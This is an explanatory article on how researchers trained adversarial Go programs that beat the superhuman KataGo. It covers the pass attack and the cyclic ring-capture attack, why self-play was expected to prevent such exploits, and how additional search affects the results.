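# Adversarial Attacks on Superhuman Go Programs and the Gaps Left by Self-Play Training

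## How do Go programs learn from self-play, and why was this expected to make them hard to exploit?

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go. David Wu published it in 2019, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download. It learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself, starting from random moves and without imitating human games. The method comes from the AI company DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, and its successor AlphaZero. From 2022 on, researchers trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, and some succeeded despite playing so badly that amateurs could beat them.

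In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose to attack KataGo because they expected its strength and the way it had learned to make it an unusually hard target.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with Black going first. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group (diagonal contact does not count), and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. No move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. This rule matters most in a ko, a shape in which the players could otherwise recapture single stones from each other forever.

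Under the capture rule, a surrounded group is permanently alive if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. If the group is white, a black stone placed in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because White would still have the other eye. Black can therefore never fill both. A surrounded group without two eyes usually dies unless it first captures some of the stones around it, which often depends on which side has more liberties. Strong players judge whether a group is alive or dead long before anyone carries out the capture, and misjudging a large group can decide a game.

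A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The relevant rules are those John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in *The game of Go*, which defines the whole game in ten short rules and leaves nothing to the players' agreement. Scoring is by area. A player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty intersection from which paths of empty intersections lead only to her colour. White usually receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues set the komi at 6.5, and the half point rules out ties.

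Human players normally agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The basic Tromp-Taylor rules have no such step, so a doomed stone that nobody has captured still counts for its owner. The empty area around it scores for neither player because it touches both colours. KataGo's version of the rules does remove enemy stones from areas that an algorithm can prove safe even if the owner passes on every turn. Wang and colleagues used this version because KataGo had trained on it at least as often as on any other set of rules.

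### Networks and tree search

KataGo evaluates a position with a neural network that has two main outputs. The first, usually called the policy network, gives each legal move a probability, which is high for moves that are likely to be good. The second, the value network, estimates the chance of winning. The two share most of their layers, which are convolutional, so each layer combines information from small overlapping neighbourhoods of the board. This makes distant parts of the board hard to connect, so Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added layers that summarise the whole board and feed the summary back to every point.

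The program does not have to play the policy network's favourite move. It can first look ahead by tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing a move at every position it meets, until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain. The program adds that position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the averages along the path. One such step is a visit. At each position on the way down, when it is KataGo's turn, the search takes the move c with the highest value of

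V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of all positions examined so far after move c, P(c) is the probability the policy network gave the move (its prior), n(c) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The constant α sets how much the search explores; Wu used 1.1. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits.

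How soon the search tries a move depends heavily on the move's prior. After 10,000 visits to a position, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 100 has an exploration bonus of 1.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1.1. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the bonus is 0.011. KataGo provisionally rates an untried move up to 0.2 below the average for the position, so the search will have tried the 1-in-100 move well before 10,000 visits but may still not have tried the 1-in-10,000 move.

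On the opponent's turns in the tree, the search applies the same formula with the signs reversed and takes the reply that is worst for KataGo. It still uses KataGo's own priors, so the simulated opponent is in effect another KataGo. Once the visits run out, the program picks a move at random, with each move's probability rising with its visit count n(c). With only one visit per move, the program does not look ahead and plays directly from the policy network.

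### The training loop

In training, the current network plays both sides of a game, with search. For the positions it keeps, the program records how the search divided its visits among the moves and who went on to win. The network then trains on a sample of recent positions to reduce the loss

L = −1.5 · Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + a small penalty on large weights

In the first sum, z is the actual result and ẑ is the value network's prediction of it. In the second, π is the distribution of visits from the search and π̂ is the policy network's output. Search with a given network generally plays better than the network alone, so each round of training teaches the policy to imitate a somewhat stronger player. The improved policy then guides a better search in the next round. In Wu's original run, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before it replaced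 it in self-play.

The two outputs have conflicting training needs. Value training needs many games, because each game yields only one noisy result. Policy training needs deep searches, because a shallow search hardly departs from the prior. Wu compromised by searching deeply on a quarter of the turns (600 visits at first, then 1,000), playing the rest quickly (100, then 200), and keeping only the deeply searched positions as training data. He also trained the network to predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the error in its ownership prediction shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not.

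A program that played only its preferred moves would never learn that a different one was better. KataGo therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root of the search tree on deeply searched turns, with a weight of 25 percent. It also guarantees each root move that has had at least one visit a minimum of √(2 · P(c) · N) visits, so that one poor early evaluation does not end the search of that move. If the move still turns out badly, KataGo removes the extra visits from the training target. The games also vary in board size, komi and details of the rules.

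### Scale and strength

Wu's first published run lasted 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. He estimated that it took about a fiftieth of the computation used for ELF OpenGo, a comparable program from Facebook. Later runs were much larger. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked in 2022, which they called Latest, came from a public run that uses computing time donated by volunteers. They estimate that its training took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one GPU running for a day), along with 56.6 million self-play games and 2.9 billion rows of training data. The public run has continued, and by November 2026 KataGo's training site listed 106 million games in that run alone.

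Latest's strength depends on how many visits it gets per move. Wang and colleagues estimated it on the Elo scale of a public ranking of professionals, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten games in eleven. Without search, Latest has an estimated rating of roughly 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits per move it would rank among the world's top 500 players, and beyond about 128 it is superhuman. At 512 visits its estimated rating is 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human at the time.

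These figures are extrapolated, because Latest had not played the leading professionals. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four of the world's top 30 players, then used matches between programs to estimate Latest's strength. They note that this method assumes strength is transitive, meaning that a program that beats ELF OpenGo would also beat the professionals ELF OpenGo defeated. More direct evidence from 2026 also suggests superhuman strength, although it concerns a later KataGo. The Chinese outlet 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, yet observers had expected Shin to lose.

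### What exploiting a program means

Playing strength is an average over the opponents a program happens to meet. Exploitability measures the worst case. For a fixed player π it is

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

where u(π′, π) is the average payoff that an opponent π′ earns against π, and v is the value of the game, the payoff that opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let the players take each colour equally often. Then v is 0, and a perfect player has an exploitability of 0. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for anyone to compute the maximum. Any particular opponent still gives a lower bound: if one wins three games in four, the player's exploitability is at least 0.5.

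No practical program reaches an exploitability of 0, and Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots somewhere, but they did not know how hard these would be to find. Even 2.9 billion training positions are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible board configurations, so a network has to generalise in almost every position it plays. Generalising works where training has covered similar situations. A coverage gap is a set of situations that training visits too rarely for the network to learn reliable behaviour there. Some of these gaps were known from earlier Go programs, and Wang and colleagues credit Wu's changes to the network and its training with protecting KataGo from several of them.

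An opponent might beat KataGo because it has found a gap in KataGo's play or because it is better at Go. Non-transitive results, as in rock-paper-scissors, distinguish the two cases. If an adversary beats KataGo but loses to an amateur whom KataGo beats, then the adversary's wins depend on something particular about KataGo.

### Why self-play looked like a safeguard

The simplest reason to expect a self-play program to be hard to exploit is that it always trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Most machine-learning systems train on data that was not chosen to make them fail. Researchers who want a robust image classifier must deliberately generate misleading images and train on them, which helps to a degree. In Go, self-play produces hostile examples automatically. If KataGo has a weakness that its copy can find, the copy exploits it, the loss goes into the training data, and the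 weakness shrinks. The opponent also improves at the same pace as the program. Wang and colleagues therefore expected that self-play would already have found the easy exploits and trained KataGo to resist them. This argument covers only the weaknesses that the copy actually finds, with the help of noise and forced exploration.

A more formal argument comes from game theory. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who plays either strategy has an exploitability of 0. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium. The classic example is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951. In every round, each player adopts the best reply to the opponent's average play so far, and in the long run these averages approach an equilibrium.

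KataGo's training resembles this only loosely. It plays against its current network rather than an average of all past ones, and each round of training yields some improvement rather than the best possible reply. These differences matter in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that always trains to beat its latest self goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new strategy beats the last, but the learner never becomes harder to exploit. If the strongest Go strategies also beat one another in cycles, the convergence results would give little assurance that KataGo is hard to exploit.

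Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, hypothesised that the games people enjoy share a common geometry. If all possible strategies for a game were stacked by overall strength, with the width at each height showing how many rock-paper-scissors cycles exist there, the stack would look like a spinning top. It would be narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to play as badly as possible. It would be wide in the middle, where there are many mediocre strategies, each suited to beating particular opponents. It would narrow again towards perfect play, where results depend almost entirely on skill and little on style.

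"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves one part of this picture, the wide middle of the top, by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In the artificial construction used for the proof, each player spends the opening spelling out an identification number in stones on its own half of the board, reads the other player's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. Such strategies are weak, and no human would play them.

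The narrow tip is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues supported with experiments. For each of a range of games, they assembled about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, including some set up to lose on purpose. They then sorted the players into clusters by finding an equilibrium mix for the whole pool, putting the players in that mix into the first cluster, and repeating the process with the remaining players. A larger cluster indicates more non-transitivity at that level. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank quickly towards both ends. *JiangJun* (2023) later found the same shape in real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with non-transitivity fading at both high and low ratings.

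This matters for robustness because it affects how many opponents a program must train against. Czarnecki and colleagues showed that a learner keeps improving if it trains against a population of opponents large enough to span the cycles at its own skill level. At low levels, the population has to be very large. Near the highest level a handful may be enough, and if the cycles vanish, one will do, which is ordinary self-play. Tree search also helps because it starts a program at a higher level, above many of the cycles. This would explain why plain self-play succeeded in Go.

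It is less clear how well this account applies to KataGo. The clustering experiment used Go on a 3×3 board, and even there the strongest players did not converge on a single best strategy. The players in the pool were also general-purpose, with none trained to beat a specific opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves suspected that learning algorithms might suffer more from non-transitivity than people do, and pointed to exploits that human players had found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

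Still, the hypothesis can be tested. If strong play in Go is close to transitive, then any program that reliably beats KataGo at superhuman settings should itself be a very strong Go player and beat amateurs easily. It should also take a lot of computation to train, since the obvious way to get such a player is to train it for longer than KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested both predictions by looking for an adversary that would beat KataGo but lose to players KataGo beats, and by measuring the computation used to train it.

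## How were strategies that beat KataGo found?

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They call the network the adversary and that version of KataGo the victim. They adapted KataGo's training code, mainly changing the opponent and how the search predicts the opponent's replies.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do and what it knows. Here, the adversary is an ordinary player that can influence the victim only by placing a stone on a legal point or passing. Wang and colleagues took this setting from earlier attacks on simulated robots.

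The attacker can give the victim's network any position and see the outputs, but it cannot read the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much access, even if its maker keeps the weights secret. KataGo's weights are public, so Wang and colleagues imposed this limit on themselves.

The victim is also frozen, meaning it does not learn during the attack. This matches how people use Go programs. KataGo's network does not change between games, so a strategy that beats it once can keep beating it.

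Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats. A stronger Go player would not have met that goal, even if it took little compute to train.

### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues had an adversary network play against a victim, a copy of KataGo whose weights were fixed. They call this procedure victim-play. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its own turn, rather than from both sides' turns as in self-play, because including the victim's turns would have trained it to imitate the victim. Otherwise, victim-play resembles KataGo's own training.

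The adversary needed a modified version of KataGo's search, because the original search models the opponent as a copy of the program running it. An adversary using the original search would plan against a copy of itself and miss any trap that only KataGo falls into.

Wang and colleagues wrote two versions of a search that uses the victim's network to model the victim's moves. In the sampling version, the search chooses the adversary's moves with KataGo's usual formula and draws each of the victim's moves at random from the probabilities given by the victim's policy network. If that network gives passing a probability of 90 percent, the victim passes in about nine in ten of the continuations from that position. The visit counts and value averages leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move, presumably because the adversary's network never trains on them.

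Sampling exactly models a victim that does not search, but it underestimates one that does. The recursive version corrects for this by running the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by roughly the number of visits the victim gets. If the adversary has 200 visits per move and the victim has 64, about 100 of the positions in the adversary's tree are victim turns. The adversary therefore needs 100 × 64 + 100 = 6,500 network evaluations per move, compared with about 200 when it uses sampling.

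Wang and colleagues trained with sampling and used the recursive version mainly to test how much a better model of the victim would help. They took five positions in which a later adversary, using sampling, had made a mistake that lost a won game against a KataGo with a million visits per move. The recursive version found the right move in all five while simulating only part of the victim's search. Two positions needed only 10 simulated visits for each of the victim's replies, and the hardest needed 100,000.

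### The random start and the curriculum

The adversary's network started with random weights because the threat model ruled out copying the victim's. Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would favour finding weaknesses over learning ordinary good play. The network had 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels for Latest, their main target. One evaluation of the adversary's network takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 33 billion for Latest's. The adversary had 600 visits per move in training.

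A random network loses nearly every game against a strong program, so at first it can learn almost nothing from the results. KataGo's extra training targets helped, because an adversary that also has to predict the final score and the owner of each point learns something about Go even from a lost game.

Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are networks saved at many stages of training. The first run began against checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and moved to the next victim whenever the adversary won more than half its games. It went through four more checkpoints before reaching Latest, and none of these victims used search. A later run had 28 stages. It began with a very early and small KataGo network, worked up to Latest without search, and then raised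 Latest's search in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072. From the 2-visit stage on, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games to move up. Such a curriculum would be harder to build against a program whose old versions are not available.

### The pass attack

The first run produced what Wang and colleagues call the pass-adversary. It makes territory in one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It then places stones inside KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo leaves them on the board and passes, predicting that it is far ahead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and it wins under Tromp-Taylor rules.

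Suppose the adversary, playing Black, has placed 48 stones, KataGo, playing White, has placed 47, and neither has captured any stones. Of Black's stones, 25 wall off a corner containing 92 empty points, and the other 23 are scattered across White's area. The remaining 174 empty points connect to stones of both colours, so they count for neither side. Black has 48 + 92 = 140 points, White has 47 + 6.5 (komi) = 53.5, and Black wins by 86.5. Two human players would have removed the 23 scattered stones as dead before counting, and White would have won by 133.5, with 250.5 points to Black's 117.

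Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against Latest playing without search. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent in every game and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, when it was in fact one move away from losing by an average of 86.3 points.

Shortly before the end of the same games, the adversary's much smaller network typically mispredicted the score by about 2 points, compared with about 223 for Latest. A network can therefore learn to evaluate such positions if it trains on enough of them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that Latest evaluates them wrongly because they look so different from the games it played against itself.

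At its best, the pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9 percent) against Latest without search. Its training took 91,800 games and 20.4 V100 GPU-days, about 0.13 percent of the computation used to train Latest. Yet it plays Go very badly. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a beginner at the game, beat it by 314.5 points with White and 253.5 with Black, according to *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors work. The adversary was at a disadvantage in those games because its search modelled Wang as if he were KataGo. But its strategy also depends on the opponent passing too early, which Wang knew not to do.

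This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern the researchers were looking for, and finding it took little compute. It is still weak evidence about superhuman play, because Latest without search is only about as strong as a weak professional.

Cruder strategies also had some success. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random moves along the edge of the board, and it won 45 percent of its games as White against Latest without search. Checkpoint 127 without search lost every game to this program and to another that played random moves anywhere. These simple programs usually won because of White's 6.5 points of komi, whereas the trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. One of the authors also tried to copy the adversary's play by hand, but this worked only with a setting that makes KataGo more likely to pass, so the adversary may be doing something subtler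 than it appears to.

The adversary learned a strategy partly specific to its victim. As the adversary trained longer against Latest, its win rate against the weaker checkpoint 127 fell to about 22 percent. An adversary trained against checkpoint 127 likewise did better against that checkpoint than against Latest.

### What a little search does to it

The pass attack fails when KataGo looks ahead. Once the search tries a pass for KataGo followed by a pass for the opponent, the simulated game ends and the search replaces the network's estimate with the actual score, which shows that passing loses.

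At first it was unclear how much search this takes. Wang and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, from November 2022, that the adversary won 54 percent of its games against Latest with 64 visits per move, when the adversary had 4,096. David Wu, KataGo's creator, could not reproduce this. According to a comment in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion that month on the web forum LessWrong, he saw the losing passes when KataGo played without search, but even a tiny amount of search made them disappear.

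For the second version, Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with settings closer to those of ordinary matches, and the attack was much weaker. Against Latest with 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15.3 percent of its games with the sampling search and 87.8 percent with the recursive one. When Latest had 16 visits, even the recursive search won only 8 percent. Giving the adversary more visits no longer helped the sampling version. *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI's website for the project, puts the limit of the attack at around 8 visits, far less search than people normally give KataGo.

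### Is this only a scoring convention?

Many Go players who looked at the published games objected that KataGo had won them. They said that the adversary's stones in the large area were dead, that any two people would have agreed to remove them, and that passing was normal. Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion concluded that KataGo had lost on a technicality of computer scoring that it had never trained for. Lan, Zhang and colleagues similarly argued in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) that the adversary still loses to KataGo if one judges the games realistically.

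Wang replied in the discussion that he and his colleagues had used the rules KataGo trained on. KataGo's network receives the current rules as part of its input. Its version of Tromp-Taylor removes dead stones only from provably safe areas, and KataGo's large areas in the published games were not provably safe. KataGo would have lost those games under every area-scoring rule set it has supported. One critic who had blamed a rules mismatch withdrew the claim after looking up the definition. Wang and colleagues had also switched off a setting that makes KataGo more likely to pass as a courtesy to human opponents.

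Another commenter raised a milder objection, which is harder to dismiss than the charge that KataGo was playing a different game. The commenter argued that the policy network's job is to suggest moves for the search, so it need not play well alone. Positions like these almost never come up, and a network trained to handle them might play slightly worse elsewhere or annoy people by refusing to end finished games. On this view, the pass attack exposes a real error in the network but hardly matters for KataGo as people use it, and the figures for play with search support that conclusion. To show anything more, the researchers needed a win that did not depend on passing.

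### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind had already faced the same scoring problem. Their paper *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) set out to measure how exploitable a program is in games too large for an exact calculation. If one player's strategy is fixed, a two-player game becomes a problem for a single learner, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best reply. Both the learner's win rate and the amount of training it needs are informative. A strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both as exploitable as possible, but the strong program's weakness is much harder to find.

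Their method, which they call approximate best response, is close to victim-play. A network learns in the style of AlphaZero against a frozen opponent, and its search samples the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy. They tested the method against a random opponent in two games small enough that they could compute the exact best response. The learned responses achieved 94 percent of the maximum in Liar's Dice and 86 percent in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker.

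They then attacked versions of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves. In chess, the learner beat an early version trained on 50,000 batches of data but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the learner, which started from random weights, never won and so had nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues' curriculum addresses this difficulty.

In Go, the learner beat AlphaZero however much search AlphaZero used, although more search made the exploit slower to find. The wins again came from the scoring. On a nearly full board, AlphaZero rated its win as certain and passed, but its opponent won under computer scoring. Search helped AlphaZero less than it helped KataGo because AlphaZero's policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not examine it until the very end of the game. In one case the search found that passing was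 bad and lowered its estimated value to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

Both projects let the attacker query a frozen opponent and make only legal moves, but they differ in purpose and in who can check the result. Timbers and colleagues wanted to give developers a way to evaluate their own programs. Their AlphaZero is not public and has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues could only estimate the strength of the AlphaZero in a later version of that study, and their estimates range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. They attacked KataGo, a public program whose strength others could test, and they say their own method is not a major conceptual advance.

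### Adding stones to the board

Lan and colleagues looked for errors that no scoring rule could explain. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside one player's territory, to see whether the program would make an obvious mistake. The idea comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it.

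No change to a Go board is too small to see, so the researchers needed another way to decide that a stone was meaningless. They used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. An altered position qualified if the examiner's estimate of the winning chances changed by no more than 0.1. The attack succeeded if the target's chosen move lowered the winning chances by at most 0.15 on the original board but by at least 0.5 on the altered one. KataGo was also the strongest of the targets, so the examiner's evaluations might have contained the same errors as the target's. To guard against this, the researchers also had the examiner evaluate the move that was best on the original board. An average game offered some 600,000 altered positions, and a quick test using only the target's network eliminated more than 99 percent of them before the examiner was run.

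By adding two stones, they could make KataGo without search choose a losing move at some point in 92 percent of their games. They tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With up to 25 visits per move, they found a losing move in every game. With 50 visits, they found one in 68 percent of the games, or 21 percent if they added only one stone.

Three amateur players then reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed in 90 percent of cases that the extra stones were meaningless. They could see that the target's move was a mistake in every case where it had not used search, but in only 70 percent of cases where it had. The mistakes seem to occur partly because the networks, which receive recent moves as input, rely too heavily on the last one. Averaging the policy network's output over two orderings of the recent moves cut the success rate of the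 one-stone attack from 84 to 58 percent.

These are mistakes in ordinary play, which the pass attack could not reveal. But the attacker edits the board, which no opponent can do, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a game into the positions they found. Their threat model fits their question of whether a program plays sensibly from any legal position, as a person can. It does not show that anyone could win a game this way. Wang and colleagues' project also began with a hand-made position of this kind, in which Black can win by connecting its columns of stones whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo plays both sides from there, Black loses 40 percent of the time.

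### Blocking the pass

To find attacks that did not rely on passing, Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own provably safe territory. A 1976 algorithm already in KataGo's code identifies that territory. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 test games against the patched program reported in the paper's main text and all 1,600 reported in an appendix, which confirmed that its wins had depended entirely on KataGo passing early.

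The patch relies on human knowledge of Go, which the AlphaZero approach was supposed to make unnecessary, so it is not a general remedy. It also makes KataGo tedious to play, lengthening games against the adversary from an average of 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game.

The patch also created a new weakness in positions called seki, where two opposing groups share their last liberties and whichever player fills one lets the other capture. Both players therefore avoid those points and pass when they have nothing else to play. The patched KataGo cannot pass, because the shared points are legal moves outside its safe territory.

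In one example from the paper, Black is ahead and the only unsettled area is a seki in the corner with two empty points. The normal Latest, playing Black with 128 visits per move, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to play on one of the two points. White then takes the other, captures the black stones and wins by 25.5 points.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the patched Latest, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. The adversary repeatedly set up a seki and beat the patched program, but it lost to the unpatched one. When they repeated the attack on patched victims from random weights, they found the cyclic attack, which also beats unpatched KataGo.

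## How does the cyclic attack win, and why does more search not stop it?

In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. The ring is worth so many points that losing it decides the game. Because the adversary removes these stones during play, its win does not depend on when KataGo passes or on which stones count as dead. Wang and colleagues checked that the passing trick played no part.

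### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player (6 dan) who co-wrote the paper, annotated a typical game in *Game analysis*, a page on FAR AI's project website. The patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, well above the number it needs to be superhuman, and the adversary plays White with 600.

White opens badly. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90 percent, and Pelrine agrees that a human playing Black in a high-level match would have a large advantage.

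At move 20, White starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, and Black surrounds it. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that it ignores White's moves there.

From move 74, White uses its "dead" stones to help set up an encirclement. Over the next hundred or so moves, it closes in on Black's stones in the top left. These stones now form a ring cut off from Black's other groups, with White stones inside and outside it.

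The ring can survive by making two eyes, capturing some of the stones around or inside it, or connecting to a friendly group. If White captures the ring first, the small white group inside is no longer surrounded, so the stones that looked dead survive.

Black's last chance to save the ring comes at move 189, when several simple moves would save it and lead to a win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks any human of KataGo's usual strength would find one at once, and that even someone who had played for only a few months might. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape. White wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

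### KataGo's estimate during the game

In most of the games it loses, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent until very late. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then the game has usually been lost for several moves.

The estimate can also swing back and forth. *Game analysis* includes a game in which the unpatched Latest had 4,096 visits per move. During a ko fight, it estimated its chance of winning at 91 percent at move 248 and at less than 1 percent on its next turn. The estimate was back above 99 percent by move 254, fell below 1 percent at move 266, returned to 99 percent at move 268 and fell below 1 percent again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. The adversary's estimate was less confident and changed much more slowly.

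Wang and colleagues also measured KataGo's error across many games, using the same kind of loss function that trains the value network. Predicting a 99 percent chance of winning a game that is then lost gives an error of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a prediction of 50 percent. In the games that KataGo lost to the adversary, its average error was higher than in self-play for most of the game. It fell to near the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end, and these games usually continue long after the capture.

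### Win rates and cost

The final version of the adversary, with 600 visits per move, had these results against Latest:

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
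| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The patch has a weakness of its own in seki positions. The adversary trained only against patched victims, but it does at least as well against unpatched ones, so it is not relying on that weakness.

The last two rows are less certain than the others because each is based on only 50 games. Their 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 69 to 91 percent and from about 58 to 84 percent. To finish these games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also ran the search in parallel, on 10 threads for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million. More threads tend to make KataGo weaker for a given number of visits. Even so, ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many when it beat professionals.

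The attack tends to end in a big win or a big loss. FAR AI's page *Cyclic attack* shows a selection of games against the patched Latest with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives away most of the board to set up the ring, so it has little left if the capture fails. The attack also needs space. Against Latest with 8,192 visits, the adversary managed to build the ring, and win, only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

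Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14 percent of the computation used to train Latest and 109 times as much as the pass-adversary needed. After 750 GPU-days (4.7 percent of Latest's training), the adversary was already winning 64.6 percent of its games against the patched Latest with 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 (7.6 percent) it was winning 94 percent. It played about a million training games, less than 2 percent of Latest's total, but each game took more computation because the victim's search had to run as well.

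All these results come from a 2022 network. KataGo's later networks judge most of the cyclic positions correctly, although Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the underlying problem is still unsolved.

### How the attack developed in training

The adversary began building rings only later in training. Wang and colleagues sampled its games at about ten points in training, with five games against each of four victims, and an expert player looked for patterns. In the early games, the adversary had no consistent strategy and mostly beat a very early KataGo network, checkpoint 39, which often misjudged how many liberties its groups had.

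After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat Latest without search. It got Latest to build a large group with few liberties, then surrounded this group with kos and with single stones that Latest could have captured on its next move. Latest often then filled one of its last two liberties to connect two groups, which let the adversary capture everything. The large group sometimes formed a ring, but more often it did not. This attack almost never worked when Latest used 4,096 visits.

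Checkpoint 39, although much weaker than Latest, now did better. When far ahead, it often made unnecessary defensive captures, some of which happened to save the large group. The analysis compares this to the play of human beginners, who defend too much because they cannot tell when they need to.

Rings became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million training steps, but it still struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues think this was because its traps were too short. They measure a trap's length in moves-to-capture, the number of moves from the victim's last chance to win until the adversary captures the ring. Successful attacks on a victim with 4,096 visits seemed to need a trap at least three moves long. Towards the end of training the traps became longer, and the adversary began to win consistently against victims with search.

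The trend continued at higher visit counts. The expert compared 25 games won against a victim with 1,600 visits and 25 games the final adversary won against a victim with ten million. Moves-to-capture averaged 6.4 in the first set and 8.4 in the second, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). The adversary partly made up for the victim's extra search by setting traps that took more moves to complete.

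### How much more search helps

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly because it could follow every line to the end of the game. Adding a realistic amount of search makes it lose to the adversary less often, but this does not prove that it judges rings better. The adversary's search models a victim without search, so its predictions become less accurate as the real victim searches more. A victim that searches more may also behave less like the victims the adversary trained against, or may build fewer rings.

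To reduce these problems, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on fixed positions. They took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits, went back to the last position in each game where it could still have won, and gave it more visits. They did the same with six games in which the trap was only three moves long. The table shows how often KataGo ranked a winning move first.

| Visits | Ten selected positions | Six three-move traps |
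|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search helps, and 500,000 visits is feasible for someone willing to wait. But these are simple mistakes by human standards. KataGo still misplayed one of the three-move traps at a million visits and found the right move only when the researchers tried 2.5 million.

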